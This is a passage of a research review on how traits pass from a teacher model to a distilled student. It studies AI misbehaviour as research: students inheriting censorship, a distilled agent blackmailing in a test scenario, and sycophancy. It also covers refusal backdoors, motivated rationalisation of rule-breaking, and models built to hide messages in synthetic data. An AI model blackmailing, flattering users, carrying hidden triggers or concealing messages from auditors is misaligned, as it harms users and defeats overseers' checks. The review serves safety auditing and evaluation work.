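The independent researcher who reproduced Google's blackmail result also studied censorship. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44 per cent of the documented facts when asked about subjects such as Tiananmen Square and the Uyghurs. As in the researcher's other experiments, the teacher answered 20,000 general prompts. The student was the pretrained Llama 3.2 3B. A judge model then checked the student's answers to 90 questions against the documented facts and calculated the share of facts that the student actively denied.

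A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training responses as politically sensitive in China. After the researcher deleted those 4, the student still denied about 35 per cent of the facts, compared with about 1 per cent for the untrained Llama model. Nearly all of the effect must therefore have come from answers on other subjects. Early follow-up work by other researchers suggests that answers about politics in general may be responsible.

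The researcher then wrote 660 prompts about China and added them to the training data. When the student was trained on Qwen's answers to them, it denied 48 per cent of the facts. When it was trained on answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B, a more honest model on these subjects, the rate fell to about 5 per cent. Supplying better answers worked where deletion had failed, as it did when Google DeepMind swapped Gemini's responses. But the added answers made up only 3 per cent of the data and covered the same subject as the test, so Qwen's influence on other political subjects may remain.

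The figure of 1 per cent for the untrained model probably makes the effect look larger than it is. A model that has had only pretraining often fails to answer a question, so it has few chances to deny a fact. The student may also deny some facts out of ignorance, because a model with 3 billion parameters probably knows little about many of these events and may have learned from Qwen to make confident statements anyway. The comparison between the two sets of 660 answers avoids both problems, but it shows what a student learns from answers about China, not what passes through unrelated answers.

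### What could explain the conflict

| | DeepSeek to GPT-OSS | Qwen to Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the training data | Financial reasoning | General prompts |
| Amount of data | A few hundred examples | About 20,000 responses |
| Student | Finished assistant, 120 billion parameters | Pretrained model, 3 billion parameters |
| Test | Gap in censorship scores, 76 political pairs | Share of facts denied, 90 questions |
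| Teacher's result | 45 points | 44% |
| Student before training | 0.4 points | 1% |
| Student after training | −1.4 points | 35% |

The subject of the training data is a likely reason that a trait passes to some students and not to others. Google's swaps suggested that a student answers a question mostly from the training examples that resemble it. A question about Tiananmen Square has more in common with general questions about history or government than with questions about option pricing. A teacher's caution or deference to officials might appear in many general answers that don't mention China, but it has little chance to appear in a calculation.

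The students also differed in their earlier training. GPT-OSS-120B had been through OpenAI's post-training and already had consistent ways of answering political questions, which a small amount of finance training probably wouldn't change. The Llama model had no such habits and learned how an assistant behaves almost entirely from Qwen's 20,000 responses, so little in its earlier training would have kept it from picking up Qwen's manner.

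The amount of training data also seems to affect whether a trait passes to a student. In the OLMo 3 experiments, sycophancy grew with the number of preference pairs. A trait spread thinly over many answers might be undetectable in a student trained on only a few hundred of them.

The tests are less likely to explain the conflict. CTGT's measure would show no gap if a student became evasive about every country, but GPT-OSS-120B's score on the Chinese questions did not rise either. The denial rate would rise if the student became less accurate about everything, which might inflate the 35 per cent but probably doesn't account for all of it.

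cgorlla points to the different starting weights of teacher and student, which usually prevent subliminal learning. Different starting weights did not protect the Llama student. A developer therefore can't treat them as a sufficient safeguard, at least when the training data cover many subjects.

Nobody has changed one of these differences while keeping the others fixed. Simple ways to do so would be to train GPT-OSS-120B on DeepSeek's answers to general prompts, or the Llama model on Qwen's answers about finance. CTGT plans instead to try a Chinese teacher with a student from the Qwen family. That test may be hard to interpret, because the pretrained Qwen3.5-9B showed a good deal of censorship before any distillation. The independent researcher chose Llama for this reason.

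### Ability and inclination

A student may fail to show its teacher's trait because it cannot carry out the behaviour or because it is not inclined to. The same researcher's blackmail experiments include apparent cases of both. In the scenario, the agent's goal of serving American interests conflicted with the company's plans. Qwen3.5-9B-Base, trained on responses from the same Gemma teacher as Nemotron, blackmailed in 0 to 1 per cent of runs, compared with 26 per cent for the Nemotron student. Each Qwen condition had 90 runs, so the true rate could be about 3 per cent even where no cases appeared, but that is still far below the Nemotron student's rate.

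The Llama 3.2 3B student lacked the ability to play its assigned role, so we can infer almost nothing from its results about whether it inherited the teacher's willingness to blackmail. In one version of the test, it wrote up to 80 emails as all the other characters and none as the agent it was supposed to play. In a stricter version, 28 of 60 responses broke down into gibberish. It proposed blackmail once in 30 runs with the conflicting goal.

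Qwen3.5-9B-Base followed the scenario well enough to take part, but it seems to have lacked the inclination to use the affair. In one run, it read the emails about the affair, set them aside as personal and sent a single message warning about the change of strategy. The Nemotron student often considered using the affair, even when it decided against it. Both students used software tools unreliably, so Nemotron's earlier post-training in tool use is unlikely to be the only reason for the difference.

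Before distillation, Nemotron blackmailed in 7 of 150 runs when its goal conflicted with the company's plans, and in none of 150 when there was no conflict. Distillation raised the rate almost only in the version with the conflict. A possible explanation is that the teacher's responses strengthened a tendency Nemotron already had, and that Qwen had too little of it to strengthen. The two students also differ in size and earlier training, so the comparison cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

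General resistance to inheriting traits does not explain why the Qwen student did not pick up blackmail, because the same pretrained model inherited negative emotion from another Gemma teacher. However, blackmail requires a plan and an action, while negative emotion needs only a few words of despair.

A student's existing tendency toward a trait does not always predict whether training will strengthen it. In an informal experiment, the pretrained OLMo 3 32B claimed to be Claude in 4 per cent of its answers about its identity and DeepSeek in another 4 per cent. After fine-tuning on responses from Claude Sonnet 4, it claimed to be Claude 53 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent after fine-tuning on human-written responses. Fine-tuning on responses from DeepSeek-V3 had little effect on its claimed identity. Since the two identities were equally common at the start, the different results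 must have come from something about the teachers' responses or from what the student associated with them.

### Sampled text and token probabilities

Whether a trait passes to a student also depends on the form of the training signal. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared two hidden properties of a teacher. One was an improvement on a benchmark, gained by training on the benchmark's questions. The other was a backdoor, a hidden behaviour (here, refusing to answer) that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

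The teachers were small Qwen and Gemma models, and each taught a student of its own size and a smaller one. The students trained on 3,000 number sequences or on answers to 3,000 ordinary questions. In each case, they learned either from the teacher's sampled text or from the probabilities it gave to possible tokens. The table shows percentages averaged over the four students. GPQA consists of hard science questions and ARC of school science questions.

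| Training data | GPQA, correct | ARC, correct | Refusals with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.3 | 72.7 | 0.8 |
| Numbers, sampled text | 29.4 | 75.1 | 1.1 |
| Numbers, probabilities | 28.2 | 74.7 | 5.0 |
| Ordinary answers, sampled text | 31.1 | 75.9 | 1.1 |
| Ordinary answers, probabilities | 31.1 | 75.2 | 57.5 |

The benchmark gains passed about as well through sampled text as through probabilities. The backdoor did not pass through sampled text at all, although the teachers refused at least 99 per cent of the time when they saw the trigger. One Gemma student trained on probabilities from ordinary answers refused 85.5 per cent of the time. These figures are for the trigger that passed most easily. Averaged over all four triggers that Mansurov and colleagues tried, the figure in the last row would be 31 per cent.

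They attribute the difference to how often the teacher's behaviour shows. Training on a benchmark changes the teacher's choices in many places, so its sampled text carries some trace of the changes. A backdoor is meant to leave answers unchanged when its trigger is absent. Suppose it still raises the chance that such an answer begins with a refusal from 0.05 to 0.2 per cent. A sample of 3,000 answers would then contain about 6 refusals instead of 1 or 2, which gives a student trained on the text very little to learn from. A student that sees the teacher's probabilities is shown the difference at the start of all 3,000 answers, even if the teacher never refuses.

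The student learns the teacher's behaviour but not its wording. The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence. The students also refused, but none of them reproduced that sentence.

The evidence on benchmarks is weaker than the averages suggest. On GPQA, the students began near 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options. The smallest Qwen student gained 3.5 points on GPQA from the benchmark-trained teacher's number sequences, but it also gained 2.0 points from those of a teacher without benchmark training. Its ARC results are more convincing, because the benchmark-trained teacher's sequences raised its score from 50.0 to 56.3 per cent, while the other teacher's lowered it to 47.4. The Gemma students hardly changed on ARC, perhaps because one of them was already close to 90 per cent. Most of the results come from a single training run.

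Enough sampled text can pass on a conditional behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues used number sequences alone to pass on their teacher's conditional habit of answering in French, although this took far more data than training on the teacher's probabilities. The 3,000 examples used by Mansurov and colleagues may have been too few. The training method changes the risk that a trait will pass, but doesn't strictly determine which traits do.

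Sycophantic agreement is also conditional, since it appears only when a user objects. A generator's answers to single questions might therefore teach a student little about giving way, while its token probabilities might teach more. But OLMo 3's preference pairs made the student more sycophantic through text alone, which is a reason not to assume that text passes on little sycophancy. Those pairs differed from the data in the refusal experiment, because they trained the student on the contrast between two teachers and were far more numerous.

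### Motivated reasoning

Some traits pass through sampled text even when the student and teacher have different starting models. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) reports this for motivated reasoning, in which a model argues its way to a choice it already favours. The teacher was a version of Qwen3.5-9B that had learned through reinforcement learning to prefer gambles to guaranteed outcomes and sometimes rationalised its choices.

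Supervised fine-tuning on this teacher's responses passed the habit to three students: the original Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 12B and a Llama model already trained on DeepSeek's reasoning. Only the Qwen student started from the same model as the teacher. The responses included the teacher's reasoning and its final answers, so these students had far more to imitate than students trained on number sequences.

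Koghuashvili used three training sets for the Qwen students. The first contained dilemmas in which a rule required the guaranteed option. The second was 10 per cent such dilemmas and 90 per cent everyday tasks. In the third, either option was allowed, so no answer could break a rule. The original Qwen3.5-9B produced matching responses for three comparison students. A student trained on the motivated teacher's responses could learn to rationalise breaking a rule even when those responses came from the third set.

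There are at least two ways this could happen. The student might learn the teacher's way of arguing and use it when a rule forbids a gamble. Or it might learn only to prefer gambles, and produce the excuses itself when it meets such a rule. In the second case, the training data need not contain any bad arguments. Training a student on responses that choose the gamble without giving reasons would help distinguish the two explanations.

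The source is a short forum post from the end of November 2026 about one artificial preference in models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, but it adds a case in which a trait learned through reinforcement learning passed to models from other families through ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The preference was visible in ordinary choices, and the student could carry it into situations where a rule forbade it. The backdoor experiment, by contrast, might suggest that a behaviour tied to a special situation does not pass to a student trained only on text.

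## Why evaluations can miss an inherited trait

In the experiments described so far, researchers knew which trait they were looking for and wrote a test for it. A developer who trains a model on a generator's outputs usually relies instead on standard pre-release tests. In April 2025, OpenAI's standard tests failed to stop the release of a version of GPT-4o so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI attributes the fault mainly to changes in the reward, not to a generator's outputs, but the same tests would probably have missed an inherited fault too.

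### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

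OpenAI's update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Data from a new generator is likewise only one part of a training run, and testing it separately may not reveal how it interacts with the other parts.

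OpenAI describes these checks before launch:

| Check | Result for the April update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests, aimed mostly at malicious users | Did not block the launch |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
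| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, but they did not call it sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose the good results from users over the testers' impressions and launched the model, which it has since called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured what users like, and users often like sycophantic replies. The thumbs-up ratings used in training had the same weakness, so the test could not correct the error that the reward had introduced.

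OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It promised changes to training and system prompts and more user testing before launch, but did not mention that a sycophancy test had been missing. OpenAI acknowledged this in its May statement. The company had been researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that work part of its launch process. It was adding sycophancy tests and would let problems with personality, reliability, deception or hallucination block a launch even when the A/B results were good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for users and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing.

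Neither statement is evidence that the withdrawn version's outputs were used to train a later model. Its outputs could have been used this way, because OpenAI's supervised fine-tuning uses responses written by humans "or existing models", but the company does not name those models.

### High scores and frequent guessing

Tests of mathematics and coding are no better at finding miscalibration. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second in November 2026, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Yet when GPT-6.2 Astra could not answer a factual question correctly, it guessed 59 per cent of the time. In October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed in 4 per cent of such cases, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

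These figures come from one of the nine evaluations, which the firm describes in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It calls the figure the hallucination rate and defines it as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted).

The evaluation also has a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise refusals. Table figures marked with an asterisk are calculated from the firm's rounded numbers.

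| Model | Right answers (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Net score | Guessing rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2* | 46 | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5* | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65* | 17* | 48 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12* | 67 | 57* |

A model that often guesses can still score well, even when the score penalises mistakes. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score because it knows many of the answers, although it seems to guess on more than half of the questions it gets wrong or leaves unanswered. A student that picked up this habit without the knowledge would do much worse. If it knew 40 per cent of the answers and guessed wrongly on 57 per cent of the rest, it would get 34 per cent of all questions wrong, and its net score would be 6.

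A rise in the index does not show whether a model guesses more or less often. GPT-6.2 Astra was more capable than GPT-6 Astra, scoring 5 points higher on the index, but it also guessed more often. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate in October was 50 per cent. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 9 points higher than Argon and also guessed more often. But guessing can fall without any loss of knowledge. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a guessing rate of 51 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no drop in accuracy.

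The guessing rate only partly measures calibration, because it leaves out how sure the model sounds. A developer would still need to compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy to find the kind of fault the Salesforce team studied.

Capability is also a poor guide to sycophancy. *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, a 2025 comparison of 18 models, found that the models had become similar in core reasoning ability but still varied widely in sycophancy. A developer who chooses a generator by its benchmark scores therefore learns little about either trait.

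### How many questions a small shift requires

A developer with the right test can still miss a small change. Suppose that a model gives up a correct answer under pushback 12 per cent of the time before training on a generator's outputs and 14 per cent afterwards. To detect the difference, one usually sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent and asks for an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference (the test's power). If each model answers its own random set of questions, the number needed per model is approximately

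n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent level and 0.84 to 80 per cent power. For 12 and 14 per cent this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.1056 + 0.1204) / 0.0004 ≈ 4,400.

The difference is squared in the denominator, so halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of questions.

| Sycophancy rate before → after (%) | Questions needed per model |
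|---|---|
| 12 → 13 | 17,200 |
| 12 → 14 | 4,400 |
| 12 → 16 | 1,200 |
| 12 → 20 | 330 |
| 12 → 32 | 65 |

The last row is the change that preference training produced in OLMo 3. A test for that form of sycophancy would have needed only about 65 questions to detect it. But even with 1,000 questions, a two-point rise would reach statistical significance only about a quarter of the time, so a developer who saw no significant change might wrongly conclude that there was none. Two points can matter in a widely used product, because they amount to 20,000 more wrong concessions in a million conversations where a user disputes a correct answer.

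Giving both models the same questions makes a small difference between them easier to detect, because they will respond alike to many of the questions. If the new model alone gives way on 5 per cent of questions and the old model alone on 3 per cent, about 1,600 shared questions are enough to detect the two-point difference.

Asking one question in several wordings provides less information than asking the same number of different questions. Blank and colleagues used 11 wordings for each of 1,000 questions, or 11,000 exchanges per model. If responses to different wordings of the same question had a correlation of 0.3, the 11,000 exchanges would provide about as much information as 11,000 / (1 + 10 × 0.3) = 2,750 independent exchanges.

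Testing for many traits at once makes small shifts harder to detect. With 20 traits and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm for each, at least one false alarm is likely even if nothing has changed. A common correction divides the 5 per cent by 20, which raises the 1.96 in the formula to about 3.02. Detecting the two-point shift then requires about 8,400 questions per model.

Adding questions to an evaluation does not remove the variation between training runs, which was large in the owl experiments by Liu and colleagues. A large test can show that a particular student became more sycophantic, but to attribute the change to the generator, a developer would need to compare several students trained on its outputs with several trained on another model's.

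### Judges related to the generator

If a judge model shares the generator's fault, it may give high scores to student answers that show the same fault. This could happen when a company uses one model both to write the training data and to judge the student, or when the generator and judge come from the same company.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, cite earlier evidence that some judge models favour their own outputs. Their own study found a similar preference for related models. They had models from four open families judge pairs of responses to 194 prompts. Each family had a larger and a smaller model, and no judge saw its own responses. The obvious way to measure favouritism is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge looked biased by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all. But the Qwen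 responses were simply stronger and the Yi responses weaker, according to the whole panel. The researchers therefore compared different judges on the same family's responses:

bias = support from the family's own judge − average support from the other three judges.

Gemma's responses, for example, received 54.3 per cent support from the Gemma judge and an average of 45.9 per cent from the others, a bias of 8.4 points. Llama had the smallest bias, at 3.4 points, and the average across the four families was 6.7. Controlling for blind human ratings of quality did not reduce the effect, although the human raters often disagreed with each other.

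Familiar wording may explain much of this family favouritism. A judge gave each token in a related model's response about twice the probability that it gave to tokens in other responses. When Awuni and colleagues controlled for this difference, their estimate of the favouritism fell by 61 per cent. This raises a concern about inheritance, because a student trained on a generator's text learns to write text to which the generator assigns high probability. A generator used as a judge may therefore favour its student, even if the two models have different starting weights. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, a 2026 paper on judge models, cites earlier evidence that judges prefer such students. It warns that a judge's agreement with a related model is not independent verification.

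In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude judges tended to give higher scores to other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The size of this bias may depend on the model version and on whether the judge scores one response at a time or compares two.

A biased judge affects a sycophancy test in a predictable way. If p is the true rate of sycophantic replies, s the share of them that the judge flags, and f the share of other replies that it flags by mistake, the measured rate is

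s·p + f·(1 − p).

Suppose the judge flags 55 per cent of sycophantic replies and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. True sycophancy rates of 12 and 14 per cent then appear as 11 and 12 per cent, and detecting the difference takes about 16,000 replies per model instead of the 4,400 needed with an error-free judge. The problem is worse if the judge becomes more lenient because the new student writes in a familiar way. If it flags only 45 per cent of that student's sycophantic replies, the student's true rate of 14 per cent is measured as 10.6 per cent, and a real increase looks like a slight improvement. Testing more replies would make the developer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

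Nobody has measured how much more lenient a judge is towards sycophancy when the student was trained on the outputs of a model related to the judge. Studies of whether judges favour models from their own family measure overall preference, which might have little to do with leniency towards sycophancy. There is better evidence that judges are susceptible to sycophancy. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested judges for 12 biases, including sycophancy, and found severe bias of several kinds in most of them.

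Adding a second judge from the same family is not enough to correct a judge's bias. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) added misleading cues to a judge's prompt, such as a statement of which answer the user preferred. No model reached 91 per cent accuracy under every kind of cue. Having another model from the same family check the judge's verdict recovered only a fraction of the lost accuracy. Models from other families could do better, but the best choice depended on the bias.

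A developer can test directly whether a judge favours certain models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which is about an AI coach for dental hygiene, describes a check for whether a Claude judge favours models trained on Claude's outputs. The researchers compare the Claude judge's scores with those of an unrelated judge. They flag a bias only if the difference is in the expected direction and its 95 per cent interval excludes zero.

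Tests of calibration and sycophantic agreement don't need a judge if the right answers are known. Praise and emotional support are harder to test, because a judge has to decide how much is too much. Training a model against AI judges may make those judges even less reliable. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a generally critical review, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

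### What current sycophancy tests cover

Researchers have written many sycophancy tests for different situations since the GPT-4o withdrawal. The ELEPHANT benchmark tests whether models endorse users' moral conduct, and all the models tested showed sycophancy. In other tests, the user disputes a fact, and the wording of the objection alone can greatly change the result, as it did with OLMo 3.

What a model knows about the user can also affect how sycophantic it is. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgement and debate, giving them information about the user such as personality traits and preferences. This information made the models more emotionally accommodating, but whether they kept an independent view depended on the role they were playing. OpenAI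 also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. A test in which the model starts every conversation knowing nothing about the user would miss these effects.

The persona a developer assigns to a model can also affect how sycophantic it is. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* tested 13 small open models with 275 personas and found that in nine of the models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic. A student might therefore pass a sycophancy test with its default system prompt but fail when another company's prompt gives it a more agreeable persona.

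Averages can hide faults confined to a few subjects. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in only 9 per cent of them overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality, according to results the programmer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. If relationships made up 5 per cent of all these conversations and a new generator doubled the rate there to 50 per cent, the overall rate would rise by only 1.25 points. Detecting that rise would take about 8,700 conversations per model, compared with about 55 for a test limited to relationships.

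These tests compare results across models, users, personas or subjects, but they don't compare a student model with its generator. That comparison appears mainly in research on inheritance, such as the OLMo 3 study by Blank and colleagues. NVIDIA compared its student with a teacher on abstaining when uncertain, but it wanted the student to inherit that habit. Developers could make the same comparison for unwanted traits.

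OpenAI publishes its safety tests for major releases in documents called system cards. Readers could learn how the finished model behaves from a sycophancy rate in such a card, but not where the behaviour came from. To trace its source, they would also need the generator's rate and the student's rate before training, all measured on the same questions. The generator's rate alone can be falsely reassuring, because a student trained on preference pairs can become far more sycophantic than the teacher it learned to prefer, as the OLMo student did.

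### The case for dedicated tests

A developer can reasonably answer that inheritance doesn't need a special test. Sycophancy does the same harm whether it comes from a generator or from a reward, and a good test of the finished model can find it. A modest pushback test would have caught most of the large effects in the OLMo 3 experiments, and OpenAI has now made sycophancy checks part of its launch process.

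Public measurement also gives developers a reason to improve. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025, making the same case as Kalai and colleagues for penalising wrong answers. All but three of the models it tested were more likely to answer its difficult questions wrongly than correctly. A year later, the leading models had strongly positive net scores, even though the firm had removed the questions that had become too easy. The results do not seem to depend on developers having trained on the published questions. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average.

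This argument is strong for faults that somebody has thought to test for. A company may still release a model with such a fault, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra and its higher guessing rate, but its customers can at least find out. The argument is weaker for traits that have no test, such as the goblin habit of OpenAI's models, which no standard test caught. It is also weaker for traits that appear only with certain users or subjects, because a developer cannot test every combination.

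Finding a fault in the finished model also doesn't identify its source. A developer can correct a sycophantic student with further training, but if the sycophancy came from a generator's outputs and those outputs stay in the training data, the next model may learn it too.

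## What an audit of a generator's outputs can detect

A developer can also look for faults before training the student, by auditing the data it will be trained on. An audit can examine individual outputs, the generator that wrote them, the dataset as a whole, or a trial student trained on the data. Audits that take more resources can find faults that the others miss, but much of the evidence for these audits concerns faults other than sycophancy and miscalibration.

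### Individual outputs

A word search costs almost nothing and finds verbal habits, such as OpenAI models' habit of mentioning goblins, if the auditor knows which word to look for. A judge model can also cheaply find faults that have no fixed wording, such as flattery or unsupported certainty. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) reports that scoring 378,000 preference pairs with GPT-5 mini cost $500. At that price, scoring a sample of 3,000 pairs costs about $4.

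How many outputs to check depends on how rare the fault is. If a share p of responses shows it, a random sample of n responses contains at least one example with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Setting this to 95 per cent gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p,

so a fault in 1 response per 1,000 requires a sample of about 3,000. That assumes the judge recognises every example. If it recognises only 55 per cent, the developer needs about 5,400 responses. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the sound ones, the sample will produce about 54 false alarms and 3 real finds, and someone has to read them all.

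An audit needs fewer conversations if it samples only those where the fault can occur. Suppose that users object in 1 conversation per 100 and that the generator wrongly gives way in a tenth of those. The fault then appears in 1 conversation per 1,000, and a developer who samples at random needs about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling only conversations with an objection reduces that number to 29.

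This works only if the data contain such conversations. Blank and colleagues found 11 factual corrections by users in OLMo 3's roughly 260,000 preference pairs, so a random sample of 3,000 pairs would have had about a 12 per cent chance of including at least one. A developer who read every pair would still have seen nothing wrong.

*You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Teachers with a preference for a certain animal paraphrased text for their students, and strict checks kept only faithful paraphrases. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text was unrelated to that preference, and by 18 points when the text contradicted it. As with number sequences, the evidence covers only teachers and students based on the same model.

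Standard filters can also miss data that make a model broadly misaligned, meaning it gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) had a model give answers based on one falsehood, such as that Britain voted to stay in the European Union, and then trained the model on those answers. In one version, the system prompt told the model to assert the falsehood and never admit it. In the other, the prompt described a world in which the falsehood was true. The researchers removed the prompts before training. The first version caused more misalignment for 11 of 12 falsehoods.

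A GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.25 per cent of the answers in any false-fact dataset as harmful. It flagged 95.5 per cent of a set of bad medical advice and 99 per cent of a set of risky financial advice, so it could recognise obvious harm. The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.25 per cent of the false-fact answers. But it flagged 49 per cent of a set of prudent financial advice, so its flags depended partly on the subject.

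A classifier that only counted words could tell the two versions apart with 89 per cent accuracy. On a fact it had not trained on, its accuracy fell to 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The texts differed mostly in wording tied to each fact, which would not help a developer decide which dataset to reject.

### The generator itself

Testing the generator directly avoids most of the sampling problem, because the developer can create the situation in which the fault appears. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests testing generators this way and recording which model produced each text.

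The test for sycophantic agreement that Blank and colleagues used takes 11,000 short exchanges per model. A developer should add wordings in which the user names a wrong answer, because those wordings reversed the ranking of the two Qwen teachers behind OLMo 3's pairs. To check calibration, the developer asks questions with known answers and compares the generator's stated confidence with its accuracy. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on the accuracy is about three percentage points.

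An audit should test the generator under the same conditions in which it will write the data, including any solutions in its prompt. It also helps to compare the generator's stated confidence with the student's accuracy on the same questions, because confidence that is justified for the generator may not be for the student.

For preference pairs, the developer has to measure two teachers. Suppose that these are the options:

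| | Chosen teacher gives way (%) | Rejected teacher gives way (%) | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 18 | 3 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Pair B | 30 | 25 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

In the OLMo 3 experiments, the student's sycophancy rose by about six points per unit of log-ratio. Pair A's log-ratio is 1.6 higher than pair B's, so pair A should produce a student about ten points more sycophantic. But a developer who tested only the chosen teachers would avoid pair B, because its chosen teacher is more sycophantic than pair A's.

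The published fit gives this choice moderate support. Students were typically five or six points from the fitted line, so a predicted difference of ten points would usually, but not always, identify the better pair. All 15 students started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and both teachers in each pair came from the same model family. Nobody knows whether the rule holds for a Qwen teacher paired with a Llama teacher.

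The ratio is also hard to measure when the rejected teacher almost never gives way. If a developer sees 2 cases in 300 exchanges, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 2.4 per cent. With a chosen teacher at 13.6 per cent, the log-ratio could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 5.1, a range that corresponds to about 20 points in the student.

A generator may also behave differently when it writes training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models to hide messages about AI welfare in their outputs, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data. An ordinary chat test would not trigger this behavior, so the developer should run some tests with the same prompts and settings that will produce the dataset.

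### The dataset as a whole

A signal too weak to detect in any one response can still show up in the average of many. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) makes this point about a different kind of audit, which tests whether a model was trained on a given collection of documents. Tests of individual documents may all fail for lack of evidence, even when a test of the whole collection detects a shift.

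Suppose a generator's sycophancy shifts a score by 0.02 standard deviations per response. Nobody would notice that in a single response, but if two generators each answer 100,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is √(2/100,000) ≈ 0.0045, and the shift is more than four times the standard error. Any other consistent difference between the generators, such as response length, could also shift the score.

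One such score comes from projecting the data onto a trait direction (also called a persona vector), like those that Vennemeyer and colleagues found for sycophantic agreement and praise. Let h(x, y) be the model's average activation over the response y to prompt x, and v_k the direction for trait k. The dataset's score for that trait is

score_k = mean over the dataset of [h(x, y) · v_k / ‖v_k‖].

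Scoring each example takes one pass through the model and no training. The developer then compares the dataset's score with that of another dataset of responses to the same prompts.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues applied eight such directions to their two versions of the false-fact data, using 70 question templates that both versions shared. Sycophancy was the only trait that clearly separated the versions on all seven facts they examined. The version that caused more misalignment scored 0.24 to 0.56 standard units higher on it. Dishonesty separated the versions on four facts and manipulativeness on three.

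It is unclear what the sycophancy score measured. The system prompt for the higher-scoring version required the model to assert a claim without qualification, which is already a compliant stance. The score may reflect only that framing and nothing a student would learn. The researchers tested the trained models for misalignment, not for giving way to users, so the higher score may not predict a more sycophantic student. They also note that the method measures only traits chosen in advance and cannot detect a fault that nobody has anticipated.

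The results for overconfidence were more regular. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made sets of increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports rules. Within each subject, the overconfidence score rose at every step. But the scores started at different levels in different subjects, so no single cut-off separated the better sets from the worse ones. A developer could use the score to compare two generators' answers to the same mathematics problems, but not to compare mathematics answers with cooking answers. Nobody has tested whether a higher score leads to a larger overconfidence gap in the student.

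OLMo 3 is a difficult case for trait directions because even refined detectors found very little sycophancy in its preference data. Fel and colleagues also warn that training against a direction can change how a model represents the trait, so that the original detector no longer measures it accurately. A newly fitted detector recovered the trait in most of their experiments. A developer who has trained against a direction should therefore recompute it before using it to audit the resulting model.

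Some methods try to work without a fixed list of traits. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), a language model reads a dataset of prompts and responses and predicts what training on it would change, if anything. A second model compares that prediction with the trained model's actual answers. A model that reads the data this way could detect a way of responding that recurs across many examples, but probably not a shift in digits or word choice that has no apparent meaning.

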